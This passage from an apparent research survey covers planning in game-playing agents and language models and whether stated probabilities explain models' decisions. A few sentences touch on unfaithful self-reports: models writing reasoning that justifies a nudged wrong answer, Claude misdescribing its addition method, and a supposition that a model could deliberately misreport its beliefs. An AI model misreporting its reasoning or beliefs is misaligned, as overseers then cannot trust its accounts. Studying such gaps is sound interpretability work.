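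The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's activity. Given the 32 numbers for one square, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and if so in which direction. Another set of probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter each square. The researchers got the correct answers by watching the agent finish the level. Each probe had only 160 parameters, and similar probes given the board instead of the network's activity did much worse. The network had therefore already computed much of what the probes predicted.

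The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Some paths grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In some examples, the agent first formed a short route that would not work and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the arrows became more accurate during the wait.

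A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether changing the plan changed what the agent did. Each answer a probe can give corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, and they could make the network represent an upward move at a square by adding the direction for "up" to that square's 32 numbers. They built levels with a short and a long route, then changed the network's activity to represent the short route as one the agent would never take and to represent a move towards the long one. The agent then solved the level by walking the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layout. Random changes of similar size did this in 28% to 34% of cases. Making the agent push a box the long way worked in 56% to 81% of cases, against 4% to 32% for random changes.

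This is strong evidence that the agent's plan drives its moves. The evidence that it evaluates alternatives is weaker, because it comes mostly from selected examples. The arrows also show only what the agent is going to do, not whether it could predict the result of a move it doesn't intend to make, which a consequence forecast might ask for. The plan was unusually easy to find because this network has separate numbers for each square. Bush and colleagues leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

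Similar evidence comes from a network built to win at chess. Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess engine that normally searches through many possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied only its policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move in a position without using the engine's search. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not. A probe of the network's activity could identify, with 92% accuracy, Leela's best move after the opponent's reply.

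To test whether Leela uses this information, the researchers changed a small detail of each position and ran the network on the changed version. They then copied the activity for one square from that run into a run on the original position. Copying it for the square where Leela's later move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the changed square and the one where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by only 0.55, which would lower 50% to 37%.

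Because the researchers chose hard puzzles that Leela solves, these results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

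Even when Leela looks ahead successfully, it may not play the move it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which the network's middle layers favoured the right move but its final output did not. The signs of look-ahead were similar to those in solved puzzles. However, the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, while most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece. When the researchers counteracted this bias, the network recovered the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

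Leela has a second output, which forecasts who will win from a given position. In 97% of these puzzles, the forecast gave Leela better chances after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The puzzles were selected because the network failed them, so this figure doesn't measure how often forecasts and moves disagree overall.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It could write a rhyming couplet by choosing the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, guessed that Claude did this until they examined it in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

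At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the researchers found active features for "rabbit" and "habit". (A feature is a pattern of internal activity that stands for a concept.) When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line, ending in "a powerful habit". When they inserted features for an unrelated word, "rabbit" or "green", in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. But as Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?*, the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

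In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for unstated planning. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular later word or idea, and this representation must also cause it to write something beforehand that makes that word or idea fit. A feature or probe that points to a later word is not enough to show planning because, as they observe, a probe could also predict the later output of a model that simply writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

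In their simplest test, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "accountant" next, it must first write "an". Among Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably wrote "an" when the coming word required it. The two smallest always wrote "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed, but they wrote "an" much more often when the researchers strengthened the models' features for the coming word, so they seemed to have an early form of the largest model's mechanism.

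Couplets require planning over more words, and studies of them disagree. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, the larger Qwen-3 models produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. They then removed the last word of the new second line and asked the model to supply it under the same change. The new rhyme was no more likely than when the model completed the original second line. The models had settled on a sound early, but there was little sign that they chose the earlier words in the second line to lead up to it.

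Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found more evidence that models write towards a rhyme. They tested 23 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, including several from the Qwen-3 family. They calculated the average difference in a model's activity between lines with two different rhymes, then added that difference to its activity at the end of a poem's first line. Before this change, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Afterwards, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to finish what was left. It supplied the new rhyme about as often as it had supplied the old one in unaltered poems. When completing their own unaltered lines in this way, all 23 models chose rhyming words more often than chance, though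 the effect was weaker in the smaller models.

Hanna and Ameisen kept their change active while the model wrote the last word, which may have hidden a small contribution from the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues removed the change before the last word, so any effect had to come from the words already written. Their test is better suited to detecting weak preparation, but the two studies also altered the models in different ways. Neither establishes how much the Qwen-3 models plan.

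Where researchers intervene also matters. Even a model that improvises must use the end of the first line to match its sound, so altering that line's last word would change the final rhyme whether or not the model had planned anything. A line break has no sound of its own, so a rhyme that depends on activity there is better evidence that the model has prepared something.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the line break with the last word of the first line in three families of models. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, more accurately in larger models. The researchers then replaced the activity there with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this redirected the rhyme in 63% of attempts at the most effective layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, even though the line break contained information about the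 rhyme. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line. The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, and its confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%.

Tests on small models have mostly found improvisation. In open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, Jacopin replaced all the activity at the line break, and the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), and the model produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Its features for "habit" affected the output only when it reached that word.

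The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it wrote a formula containing the factor (n + 2), and a feature for the "2" was already influencing the output when the model opened the formula's first bracket. Suppressing that feature made the model drop the formula and write a different program, which failed its tests. In other tasks, and at other points in the same program, the model improvised.

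Signs of preparation generally get stronger as models grow, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama model shows that size alone does not produce a plan at the line break. Researchers have mostly studied open models much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so a negative result does not rule out planning in those systems. Choosing a rhyme half a line ahead is also a very short plan, and the model carries it out in its own text, where nothing unexpected can happen.

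### No means of stating a plan, or a wrong statement

The Sokoban agent cannot state where a box will go, but this doesn't show whether it can plan. Leela outputs one kind of forecast, an estimate of who will win, but it cannot describe the line of play behind a move. For such systems, researchers have to read the plan from internal activity or infer what the system has learned from its choices, as in the theorem of Richens and colleagues.

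A language model has the words to describe its plan, so when it doesn't report one, it may be unable to or may have had no occasion to. In the couplet experiments, the model has no occasion to announce its rhyme before writing the line, but it might well name the word if someone asked.

In other cases, a model gives a wrong account of how it reached its answer. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It said it had added the last digits and carried the one, as taught in schools. Their analysis of its internal activity showed that one part of the network had estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and that the model had combined the two to get the correct answer, 95. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate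 process.

Written reasoning can also misstate a plan. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. In those cases, the models must already have been leaning towards the answer when they wrote the steps that supposedly led to it.

A model can explain its method of addition wrongly and still predict the sum, so a wrong explanation doesn't show that it can't forecast. To find out whether a model can forecast, a tester should ask about the result of a specific action in more than one way, as Maia and McClelland did with the card decks in the Iowa gambling task.

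## Do a language model's stated probabilities account for its decisions?

Economists have long studied whether people act on the beliefs they state. In a typical experiment, two people play a game in which each person's payoff depends on both moves. A player chooses a move and says how likely each of the opponent's moves is, often with a payment for accuracy. The best response is the move that would pay the most on average if the stated probabilities were right. Suppose moving up pays $10 if the opponent moves left and nothing otherwise, while moving down always pays $4. A player who gives left a 60% chance expects $6 from moving up, so up is the best response.

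In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (2002), Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter had people play the same game many times and found that the players usually chose the best response to their stated beliefs. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (2008), Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker used a series of different games, and their players often did not choose the best response. These players seemed to think more about the opponent's incentives when they stated a belief than when they chose a move. Pedro Rey-Biel's *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Normal Form Games* (2009) found that most choices were best responses to stated beliefs. Even among people, the link between stated beliefs and choices varies from game to game.

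A player who says 60% and then moves down may also just dislike risk. Experiments like these have to assume something about what players want, for example that they prefer more money to less. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues point out that such assumptions are hard to justify for a language model, which researchers can't credibly pay. But researchers can ask a model for a belief in one conversation and a decision in another, with no memory between them, so stating the belief can't affect the decision the way it can with people.

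### Betting against a stated forecast

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) told seven language models what to maximise, so that they did not have to guess the models' preferences. One version used expected money, and the other used the expected logarithm of money, which favours smaller bets. Each model first had $100 to bet on a fair coin, with a betting market giving heads a 25% chance. At that price, a dollar on heads returns $4 if the coin lands heads, so a model maximising expected money should bet all $100, and one maximising the logarithm should bet about $33. GPT-4o and the two Gemini 2.5 models placed the best bet in every version. Every model except the small Gemma 2 9B always bet on the right side.

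The researchers then used real questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, that had opened after the models' training data ended. They asked each model for its confidence, then separately showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model bet on the side favoured by its own confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT-4o models bet on the other side more often than not. When maximising the logarithm, most models placed bets further from those their confidence implied than not betting would have been. The bets weren't random, because each model mostly took the same side whichever quantity it was maximising.

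The market's probability was new information, so a sensible forecaster might move towards it. But a forecaster who moves from 70% to 50% after seeing a market probability of 40% still has reason to bet on the event. Moving partway towards the market should make bets smaller without reversing them. A more troublesome possibility is that the models bet on the outcome they thought likely, even when the market had overrated it. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet against it if the market probability is 90%. The coin task doesn't rule out this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

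Pal and colleagues also ran two experiments without betting. In one, they asked models trivia questions and offered a search tool that reliably gave correct answers, to be used only when the model was unsure. In the other, they told the model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it changed the answer. A consistent model should search more, and change its answer more often, when its confidence is low. Most models did so to a moderate degree, but Mistral's use of the search tool was almost unrelated to its stated confidence. When told their answers were wrong, the GPT-4o models were clearly the most consistent, and the Gemini models were no more consistent than much smaller open models.

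Better-calibrated models were not much more consistent. Across the experiments, the rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between task performance and consistency was higher, at 0.51. These figures are rough because they come from only seven models, but they don't support the idea that a calibrated forecaster will act on its forecasts.

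Pal and colleagues suspect that two explanations both play a part. The methods for measuring confidence may miss the belief that the model acts on, and the model may have no fixed belief that it uses across settings. Asking for a confidence figure at the end of the first answer made three open models more consistent when users later challenged them, so a figure stated in the same conversation may influence the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

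Models have a similar problem when deciding whether to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and no answer earns 0. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above 90%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering when penalties were high, and scored much worse than a rule that withheld answers based on the models' own stated confidence. The stated confidence contained useful information, but the models mostly failed to use it.

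Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer a question, report their confidence and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. Confidence was more closely related to this decision than to whether the answer was right. Confidence can predict the decision well even if a model withholds far too few answers, because the model may withhold only those it is least confident in. Stated confidence may also match a model's behaviour but be a poor forecast of whether the model is right.

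### Two tests that need no known preferences

A model may not maximise what it is told to maximise. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin and colleagues, revised version) introduces tests that work whatever the model prefers. The tests check whether any rational agent could hold the stated probability as its real belief and still act as the model does.

Their definition of a rational agent is generous. The agent has a belief b about an unknown fact and gets an expected utility v_a(b) from each action a. It doesn't have to take the best action every time. Instead, it picks a probability q_a for each action so as to maximise

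Σ q_a v_a(b) − C(q),

where C(q) is a cost that can make it worthwhile to mix actions. Such an agent takes better actions more often but also makes some odd choices. Everything about the case that affects its choice must do so through b. The researchers never need to know the utilities or the cost.

One consequence is sufficiency. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, the decision should contain no further information about the true answer. Writing p for the stated probability, θ for the truth and a for the action, the condition is

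Pr(a | p, θ) = Pr(a | p).

Suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 0.6 chance of being ill and, in a separate conversation, diagnoses half of them as ill and half as healthy. If 80% of those it diagnosed as ill are actually ill, compared with 40% of those it diagnosed as healthy, the model has information about the patients that it did not include in its stated probability.

The stated 0.6 is perfectly calibrated in this example because 60% of the whole group is ill, so it would pass a calibration test. Forecasting 0.6 for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.24. Someone who also sees the diagnoses can forecast 0.8 and 0.4 and get 0.20, which reduces the error by a sixth.

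The sufficiency test misses some mismatches. A model that states random probabilities and acts at random passes it, because its actions contain no information about anything. Yamin and colleagues therefore also test whether decisions shift consistently with the stated probability. With two actions, the chance of choosing one of them must never fall as that probability rises.

With three actions, the condition takes more work. Suppose a model can diagnose illness, diagnose health or defer. For each action, let d_a be its utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. The expected utility of action a is then its utility for a healthy patient plus p times d_a, so a rise in p favours actions with a larger d_a. For a rational agent, the average

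m(p) = Σ q_a(p) d_a

cannot fall as p rises. If d_a is 1 for diagnosing illness, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for diagnosing health, a model that makes these choices 10%, 20% and 70% of the time has an average of 0.2. If the shares for patients with a higher p are 30%, 20% and 50%, the average rises to 0.4.

The researchers don't know the real values of d_a, so they divide patients into five groups by stated probability and search for values between 0 and 1 that make the smallest rise from one group to the next as large as possible. A negative result means no set of preferences fits the choices. The test allows any preferences, so it would also pass a model that diagnosed illness less often as its stated probability of illness rose, because a rational agent that preferred wrong diagnoses could make the same choices.

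Yamin and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about preferences, these two conditions are all that anyone can test from stated probabilities, actions and outcomes. Suppose an agent really believes the probabilities the model stated, and chooses each action as often as the model did at each stated probability. If the model's choices shift consistently with p, some set of utilities and costs makes these frequencies optimal for the agent. If sufficiency also holds, the agent's actions relate to the truth exactly as the model's do. The agent and the model then produce identical data, so no analysis of that data could tell them apart.

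The behavior of a model that passes both tests is therefore consistent with believing what it says, but the model might have no such belief or might be deliberately misreporting what it believes.

### Diagnosing patients

The researchers applied the tests to four medical tasks. Two used real patient data. In one, the model judged whether a patient had structural heart disease, and in the other, whether a patient had diabetes or prediabetes. The remaining two tasks used statistical models built by a pediatric specialist, one for fever and one for infants crying from colic. For each task, they drew 200 cases and questioned each model about every case five times. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout, which gives 16 pairs of task and model.

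All 16 pairs failed sufficiency: by a statistical measure, the action was still linked to the truth at a given stated probability. This measure shows whether a link exists, but not how much knowing the action would improve predictions of the truth. The researchers therefore also trained two predictors of the truth, one on the stated probability alone and one on both the probability and the action. The table gives the percentage by which adding the action reduced the squared error. An asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval is entirely above zero.

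| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4* | 9.9* | 22.4* | 14.6* |
| Colic | 6.3 | 6.9* | −3.5 | 11.1* |
| Fever | −0.1 | 1.9* | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | about 30* |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 15.2 |

The action clearly helped in only eight of the 16 pairs. The average gain was 16% for heart disease, about the same as in the example of patients given 0.6, and 2% for fever. Llama-4 Scout's stated probabilities left out the most, while the other models' probabilities usually contained most of the information behind their decisions. So although all 16 pairs failed, the gap was often smaller than that result suggests.

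Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not restore sufficiency for any pair. This is expected because recalibration changes equal probabilities to the same new value. If the model gave two patients each a probability of 0.6, they still share a probability afterwards, and their diagnoses can still differ.

The models did better on the other test. In nine pairs, decisions clearly shifted with the stated probability. In six others, the results were compatible with a consistent shift but did not establish a clear one. Only Llama-4 Scout on the fever task failed, by a small margin. Llama's results on the colic task show how different the two tests are, because its decisions followed its stated probability more strongly than those of any other pair but also contained a good deal of information that the probability lacked.

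Yamin and colleagues also examined whether the models' forecasts agreed with one another. Suppose a model says that a patient has a 70% chance of being physically active, and that the chance of diabetes is 10% if the patient is active and 30% if not. Its overall forecast for diabetes should then be 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30%, or 16%. The models typically departed from this rule by much more than a statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities did, and no model was consistently the best. Models that did well on the tests of belief and action did not necessarily do well on this one, so a model can act on its forecasts fairly reliably even if they contradict each other.

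Telling GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 that their probabilities would be scored by squared error had little effect. Their answers changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama's changed about twice as much, so its stated probabilities depended partly on the wording.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

These tests treat a single stated number as the model's belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat it as one imperfect measurement of a belief, much as a single exam question imperfectly measures what a student knows. They ask whether one hidden number for each case can account for everything the model says and does about that case.

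The researchers tested nine models on three kinds of case, with 500 cases of each kind. A model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each model gave 16 answers per case. Three were reports of likelihood, including a probability between 0 and 1, and 13 were decisions.

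For one decision, the researchers asked a model, for example, whether to recommend screening a patient, and gave it no rule. The other 12 decisions covered four levels of caution, each presented in three ways. For example, the researchers told a model to screen a patient if the chance of disease was at least 33.3%. They also offered a bet that gained 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point if not. In the third version, they said that missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 2p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above one third. An agent that maximises its expected payoff would therefore treat all three versions alike.

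If z is the hidden belief, the chance that the model says yes to decision j follows

log odds of yes = α_j + β_j × (log odds of z).

The number β_j must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes yes more likely. Together, α_j and β_j set the threshold, the belief at which yes and no are equally likely. The researchers also required the stated probability to equal z on average. They estimated these quantities on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

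The most capable models' likelihood reports predicted their decisions, and their decisions predicted their reports, with concordance scores between 0.8 and 0.95. Concordance extends AUROC to answers with more than two values, so a score of 0.5 again means guessing. The predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number, or allowing a more flexible relation between belief and answer, made no detectable difference.

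The researchers also predicted decisions when the question was presented in a way, or involved a kind of case, that they had left out when fitting. For the best models, these predictions remained accurate. This is better evidence of a belief than a close fit to familiar questions, because it shows that the same stated probability has similar effects in new settings.

They then tested how well a single stated probability predicted without the other answers. For the best models, it achieved over 90% of the other answers' improvement over guessing. If all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90, for instance, the stated probability alone would give at least 0.86. For weak models, it was a much poorer substitute.

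The way a decision was presented also affected weak models, which often needed a higher probability to say yes to a bet than to an equivalent instruction to screen. The strongest models showed little of this effect and came closest to the thresholds the researchers had set.

This suggests that some contradictions between belief and action are less serious than they appear. Suppose a model says an event is 60% likely but refuses a bet that gains 2 points if it happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. A researcher who compares the refusal with the stated probability will record a contradiction. But if the model accepts such bets whenever its belief is above 70%, its belief still accounts for its choices, and only the threshold is wrong. Pal and colleagues used older models than the strongest ones in this study, so their results are weak evidence of how often such contradictions occur in recent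 models.

### When one number is a noisy report

Smolin and Wilder's statistical model assumes the two properties that Yamin and colleagues tested. The 16 answers are independent of one another once z is known, which is a form of sufficiency, and a positive β_j makes decisions shift consistently with z. Smolin and Wilder tested whether any single number could be the belief, whereas Yamin and colleagues tested only the stated probability. A language model can fail Yamin and colleagues' tests and still do well on Smolin and Wilder's if its stated probability is a noisy report of a belief that guides its decisions.

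Some of this noise arises because a model can reason differently each time. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the passages. Answers given after one passage still helped to predict decisions made after another, but answers and decisions matched better when they followed the same passage, so a model's belief about a case depends partly on the run.

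Random variation in a model's reasoning matters for any test that asks for the belief and the decision in separate conversations. For example, a model might diagnose illness whenever the probability it would state at that moment is above 0.5. Half of the patients have a true risk of 0.8 and half have 0.4, but in each run the model's belief randomly moves up or down by 0.2. It will therefore state 0.6 for some patients of both kinds. When it considers those patients again in a new conversation, its belief is 0.6 or 1.0 for the high-risk ones, so it diagnoses them all as ill. For the others its belief is 0.2 or 0.6, so it diagnoses half of them as ill.

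Among the patients for whom the model first states 0.6, about 67% of those it later diagnoses as ill are ill, compared with 40% of the rest. The model fails sufficiency even though it conceals nothing and never acts against its belief. Variation between runs could therefore explain part of the failures in the medical tasks. Such variation can't easily explain why the action helped more for heart disease than for fever with all four models, because every model except Llama varied its stated probabilities less between repeated questions about heart disease than about fever.

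The decisions of highly capable models added little information about the truth beyond the belief that Smolin and Wilder inferred from all 16 answers. Their measure of this additional information averaged below 5% of the rate at which the outcome occurred. But they inferred the belief partly from the decisions themselves, which makes a low value more likely. The models and tasks also differed from those of Yamin and colleagues, so the comparison can't show how much of the earlier failure came from noise.

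A capable 2026 model's stated probability is thus a good guide to how it will decide in cases like these, though asking it several times and in different ways gives a better guide. A match between forecasts and decisions does not mean that either is accurate, since a model that acted on a confident false belief would be just as predictable.

### Forecasts about facts that the action does not change

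All of these studies use simple decisions, in which the model makes one choice and the unknown has two possible values. For example, a patient either has kidney disease or does not, and recommending a test does not change that. Because the forecasts concern a fact relevant to the decision rather than the action's results, they are not consequence forecasts in the full sense.

An agent carrying out a long task has to forecast the effects of actions it hasn't yet taken, and each action changes what it will face next. It also gathers information along the way, so its belief at the start may differ from the belief it acts on ten steps later. A test that compares the initial forecast with the later action would then record a mismatch even if the agent had acted sensibly throughout. Smolin and Wilder leave tasks that involve more than a single decision to future work.

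## Why do models with accurate predictions still choose badly?

Agents that have to gather information, plan several steps ahead or respond to another player can do much worse than their own predictions would allow. They may ignore a forecast, overlook a good action or misjudge an unfamiliar one. Researchers have seen all of these failures in experiments, mostly with models from 2025 or earlier.

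### Knowing the rule but not following it

A model has a knowing-doing gap when it states the right analysis and then takes an action that does not follow from it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with a task called a bandit problem. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from ten coloured buttons, each of which gives a random reward around a fixed, hidden average. It must divide its presses between trying new buttons and pressing the best one it has found.

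A standard solution is the upper confidence bound rule, which gives each button the score

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons that the player has rarely pressed. It is infinite for an untried button, so the rule starts by trying every button once.

The researchers told Google's Gemma 2 27B to write down the rule, compute the scores and press the button that the rule selects. They read the scores from the model's reasoning. Because the model's arithmetic was only approximate, they counted the reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the same button as their own calculation. The table shows the breakdown of presses over 64 sets of buttons. A press is greedy if the model chose the best button among those already tried when the rule selected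 a different one.

| Reasoning | Greedy press | Press the rule selects | Other press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Incorrect | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The paper reports that 87% of the reasoning was correct, although the top row adds up to 90%. Its two figures for greedy presses have different denominators. The 58% is a share of all presses, and the 64% is a share of the presses that followed correct reasoning. After correct reasoning, the model pressed the right button only 24% of the time.

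When the rule prefers a button outside the tried group, that button is untried, so every greedy press should have gone to a new button instead. In one example, the model had pressed only blue and green. It computed scores of 1.17 and 1.47 for them, wrote that the other buttons had infinite scores and high priority, and pressed green anyway. Instructions that stressed the priority of untried buttons made little difference.

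In this experiment, the model worked out what a rule required, but nobody could have forecast the reward from an untried button. The experiment therefore shows a gap between the model's analysis and its actions, but it doesn't show that the model ignored a forecast of the consequences. When the researchers made models try every button at the start, the models chose much better afterwards, so they were worse at gathering information than at using it.

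Schmied and colleagues also trained the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 by reinforcement learning, rewarding reasoning that led to higher payoffs. The smaller model then tried 12% more of the buttons. Regret generally fell, though in one setting the 9-billion model had done better before training. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap in the 27-billion model because the smaller ones struggled to compute the scores. The training results show that the models explored more, which is only indirect evidence that the gap narrowed.

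*PaperGuide* (2026) measured the gap in a model before and after training, using a similar task with three options. Qwen2.5-7B identified the best option in 13.7% of steps and chose it in 41.6% of those. A version trained to read scientific papers identified the best option in 16.5% of steps and chose it in 50.3% of those, so it still failed to choose the best option in about half of the steps where it had identified it.

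The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* uses the same name for a different problem, in which a model can write a correct algorithm but makes mistakes when it carries out the steps itself. Running the algorithm in an ordinary program avoids those mistakes. That would not have helped Gemma, which usually computed the scores well enough but then pressed a different button.

*STOCKTAKE* (2026) objects that experiments like these don't show how much the gap hurts performance in a long task. They either test single decisions with a known right answer or compare the agent with a reference that has information the agent lacks. In the second case, part of the agent's shortfall comes from missing information, so a fair comparison would give the reference only what the agent can see.

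### The gap in newer models

In at least one setting, models that reason at length before acting show a much smaller gap between judgement and action. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) gave models tasks that all required an external tool, and compared whether each model judged that it needed the tool with whether it called it. Cases where the standard version of Qwen3-235B judged that it needed the tool but didn't call it exceeded the reverse by 42.6 percentage points. For the reasoning version, the difference was 2.0 points. A difference near zero can also mean that the two kinds of mismatch were equally common, but a drop this large suggests that reasoning helps models act on their correct judgements.

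Leading models still show this gap. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested several on cancer cases. Depending on the model, 3.1% to 9.1% of items had the correct next step in the reasoning but a final decision that did not reflect it. This often happened when guidelines allowed more than one treatment and the model asked for more information instead of choosing. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, but only because it chose an action more readily, often the wrong one. The measure also counts any mention of the correct step as knowledge of it, although a model can mention a treatment without concluding that it is the best.

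Poor exploration persists too, at least when models do little reasoning. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) had models take noisy measurements of many options and then pick one. It separated the loss from never finding a better option from the loss from picking badly among the options already measured:

| Model | Exploration loss | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.04 | 0.02 |
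| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.38 |

Opus and Flash ran with reasoning switched off, and the other two models ran at their lowest reasoning setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which typically reasoned the most, was the best of the four at exploring but the worst at selecting. All four lost more by failing to explore than by selecting badly, which matches what Schmied and colleagues found in much weaker models.

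A model can also appear to choose well because it guesses from the names of the options. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), Qwen3-32B tried about one of five options on average, whether the names hinted at the best option or were misleading. Its normalised regret was 0.06 with the helpful names and 0.97 with the misleading ones.

### Foresight that agents mishandle

An agent that predicts poorly might choose better if it could look up the consequences of its actions. Qian and colleagues tested this by giving an exact copy of the environment to nine models that can interpret images. On each turn, the agent either performed an action or tried one in the copy. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake, finding a location in a three-dimensional scene, moving objects with a robot arm and solving Sokoban puzzles.

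The researchers compared three modes. In the first, the agent was not told about the copy. In the second, it could use the copy at any time. In the third, it had to simulate actions before performing them. The table gives average success in the first two modes and the share of episodes in which the agent used the copy at least once.

| Model | Without copy | With optional copy | Episodes using copy |
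|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.27 | 0.22 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.36 | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.43 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.35 | 0.27 | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.42 | 0.38 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 22% |

The usage rates imply 684 episodes per model, so a change of one or two points could easily be chance, but Llama-4-Maverick's eight-point fall is hard to explain by chance. GPT-5 rose from 0.77 to 0.89 on the frozen lake, but this had little effect on its average because far more episodes came from the navigation and robot tasks. Using the copy more often did not reliably help or hurt, since GPT-5-mini used it in most episodes and did slightly better.

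Forcing agents to simulate lowered average success on every task, and did so more than giving them optional access to simulation. Agents that simulated more often also succeeded less often, but this may be because hard episodes prompt more simulation. The forced mode is better evidence of harm because the researchers imposed simulation instead of leaving the choice to the agents. But some of the harm may come from the rules of the experiment. In the published procedure, each simulation uses one of a limited number of turns, so an agent that simulates every action first can take only half as many real actions.

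Qian and colleagues trace the failures to how agents decide when and what to simulate, how they interpret the result and how they act on it. Some agents replanned after each simulation without making progress, and others repeated the same actions in loops. On a separate set of questions about images, agents used a video generator as the simulator and tended to simulate only the answer they already favoured. If that answer was wrong, the generated scene could still look plausible and seem to confirm it. The researchers suggest simulating several possible answers and comparing them. GPT-4o helped sort the failures by cause, so these categories are less certain than the success rates.

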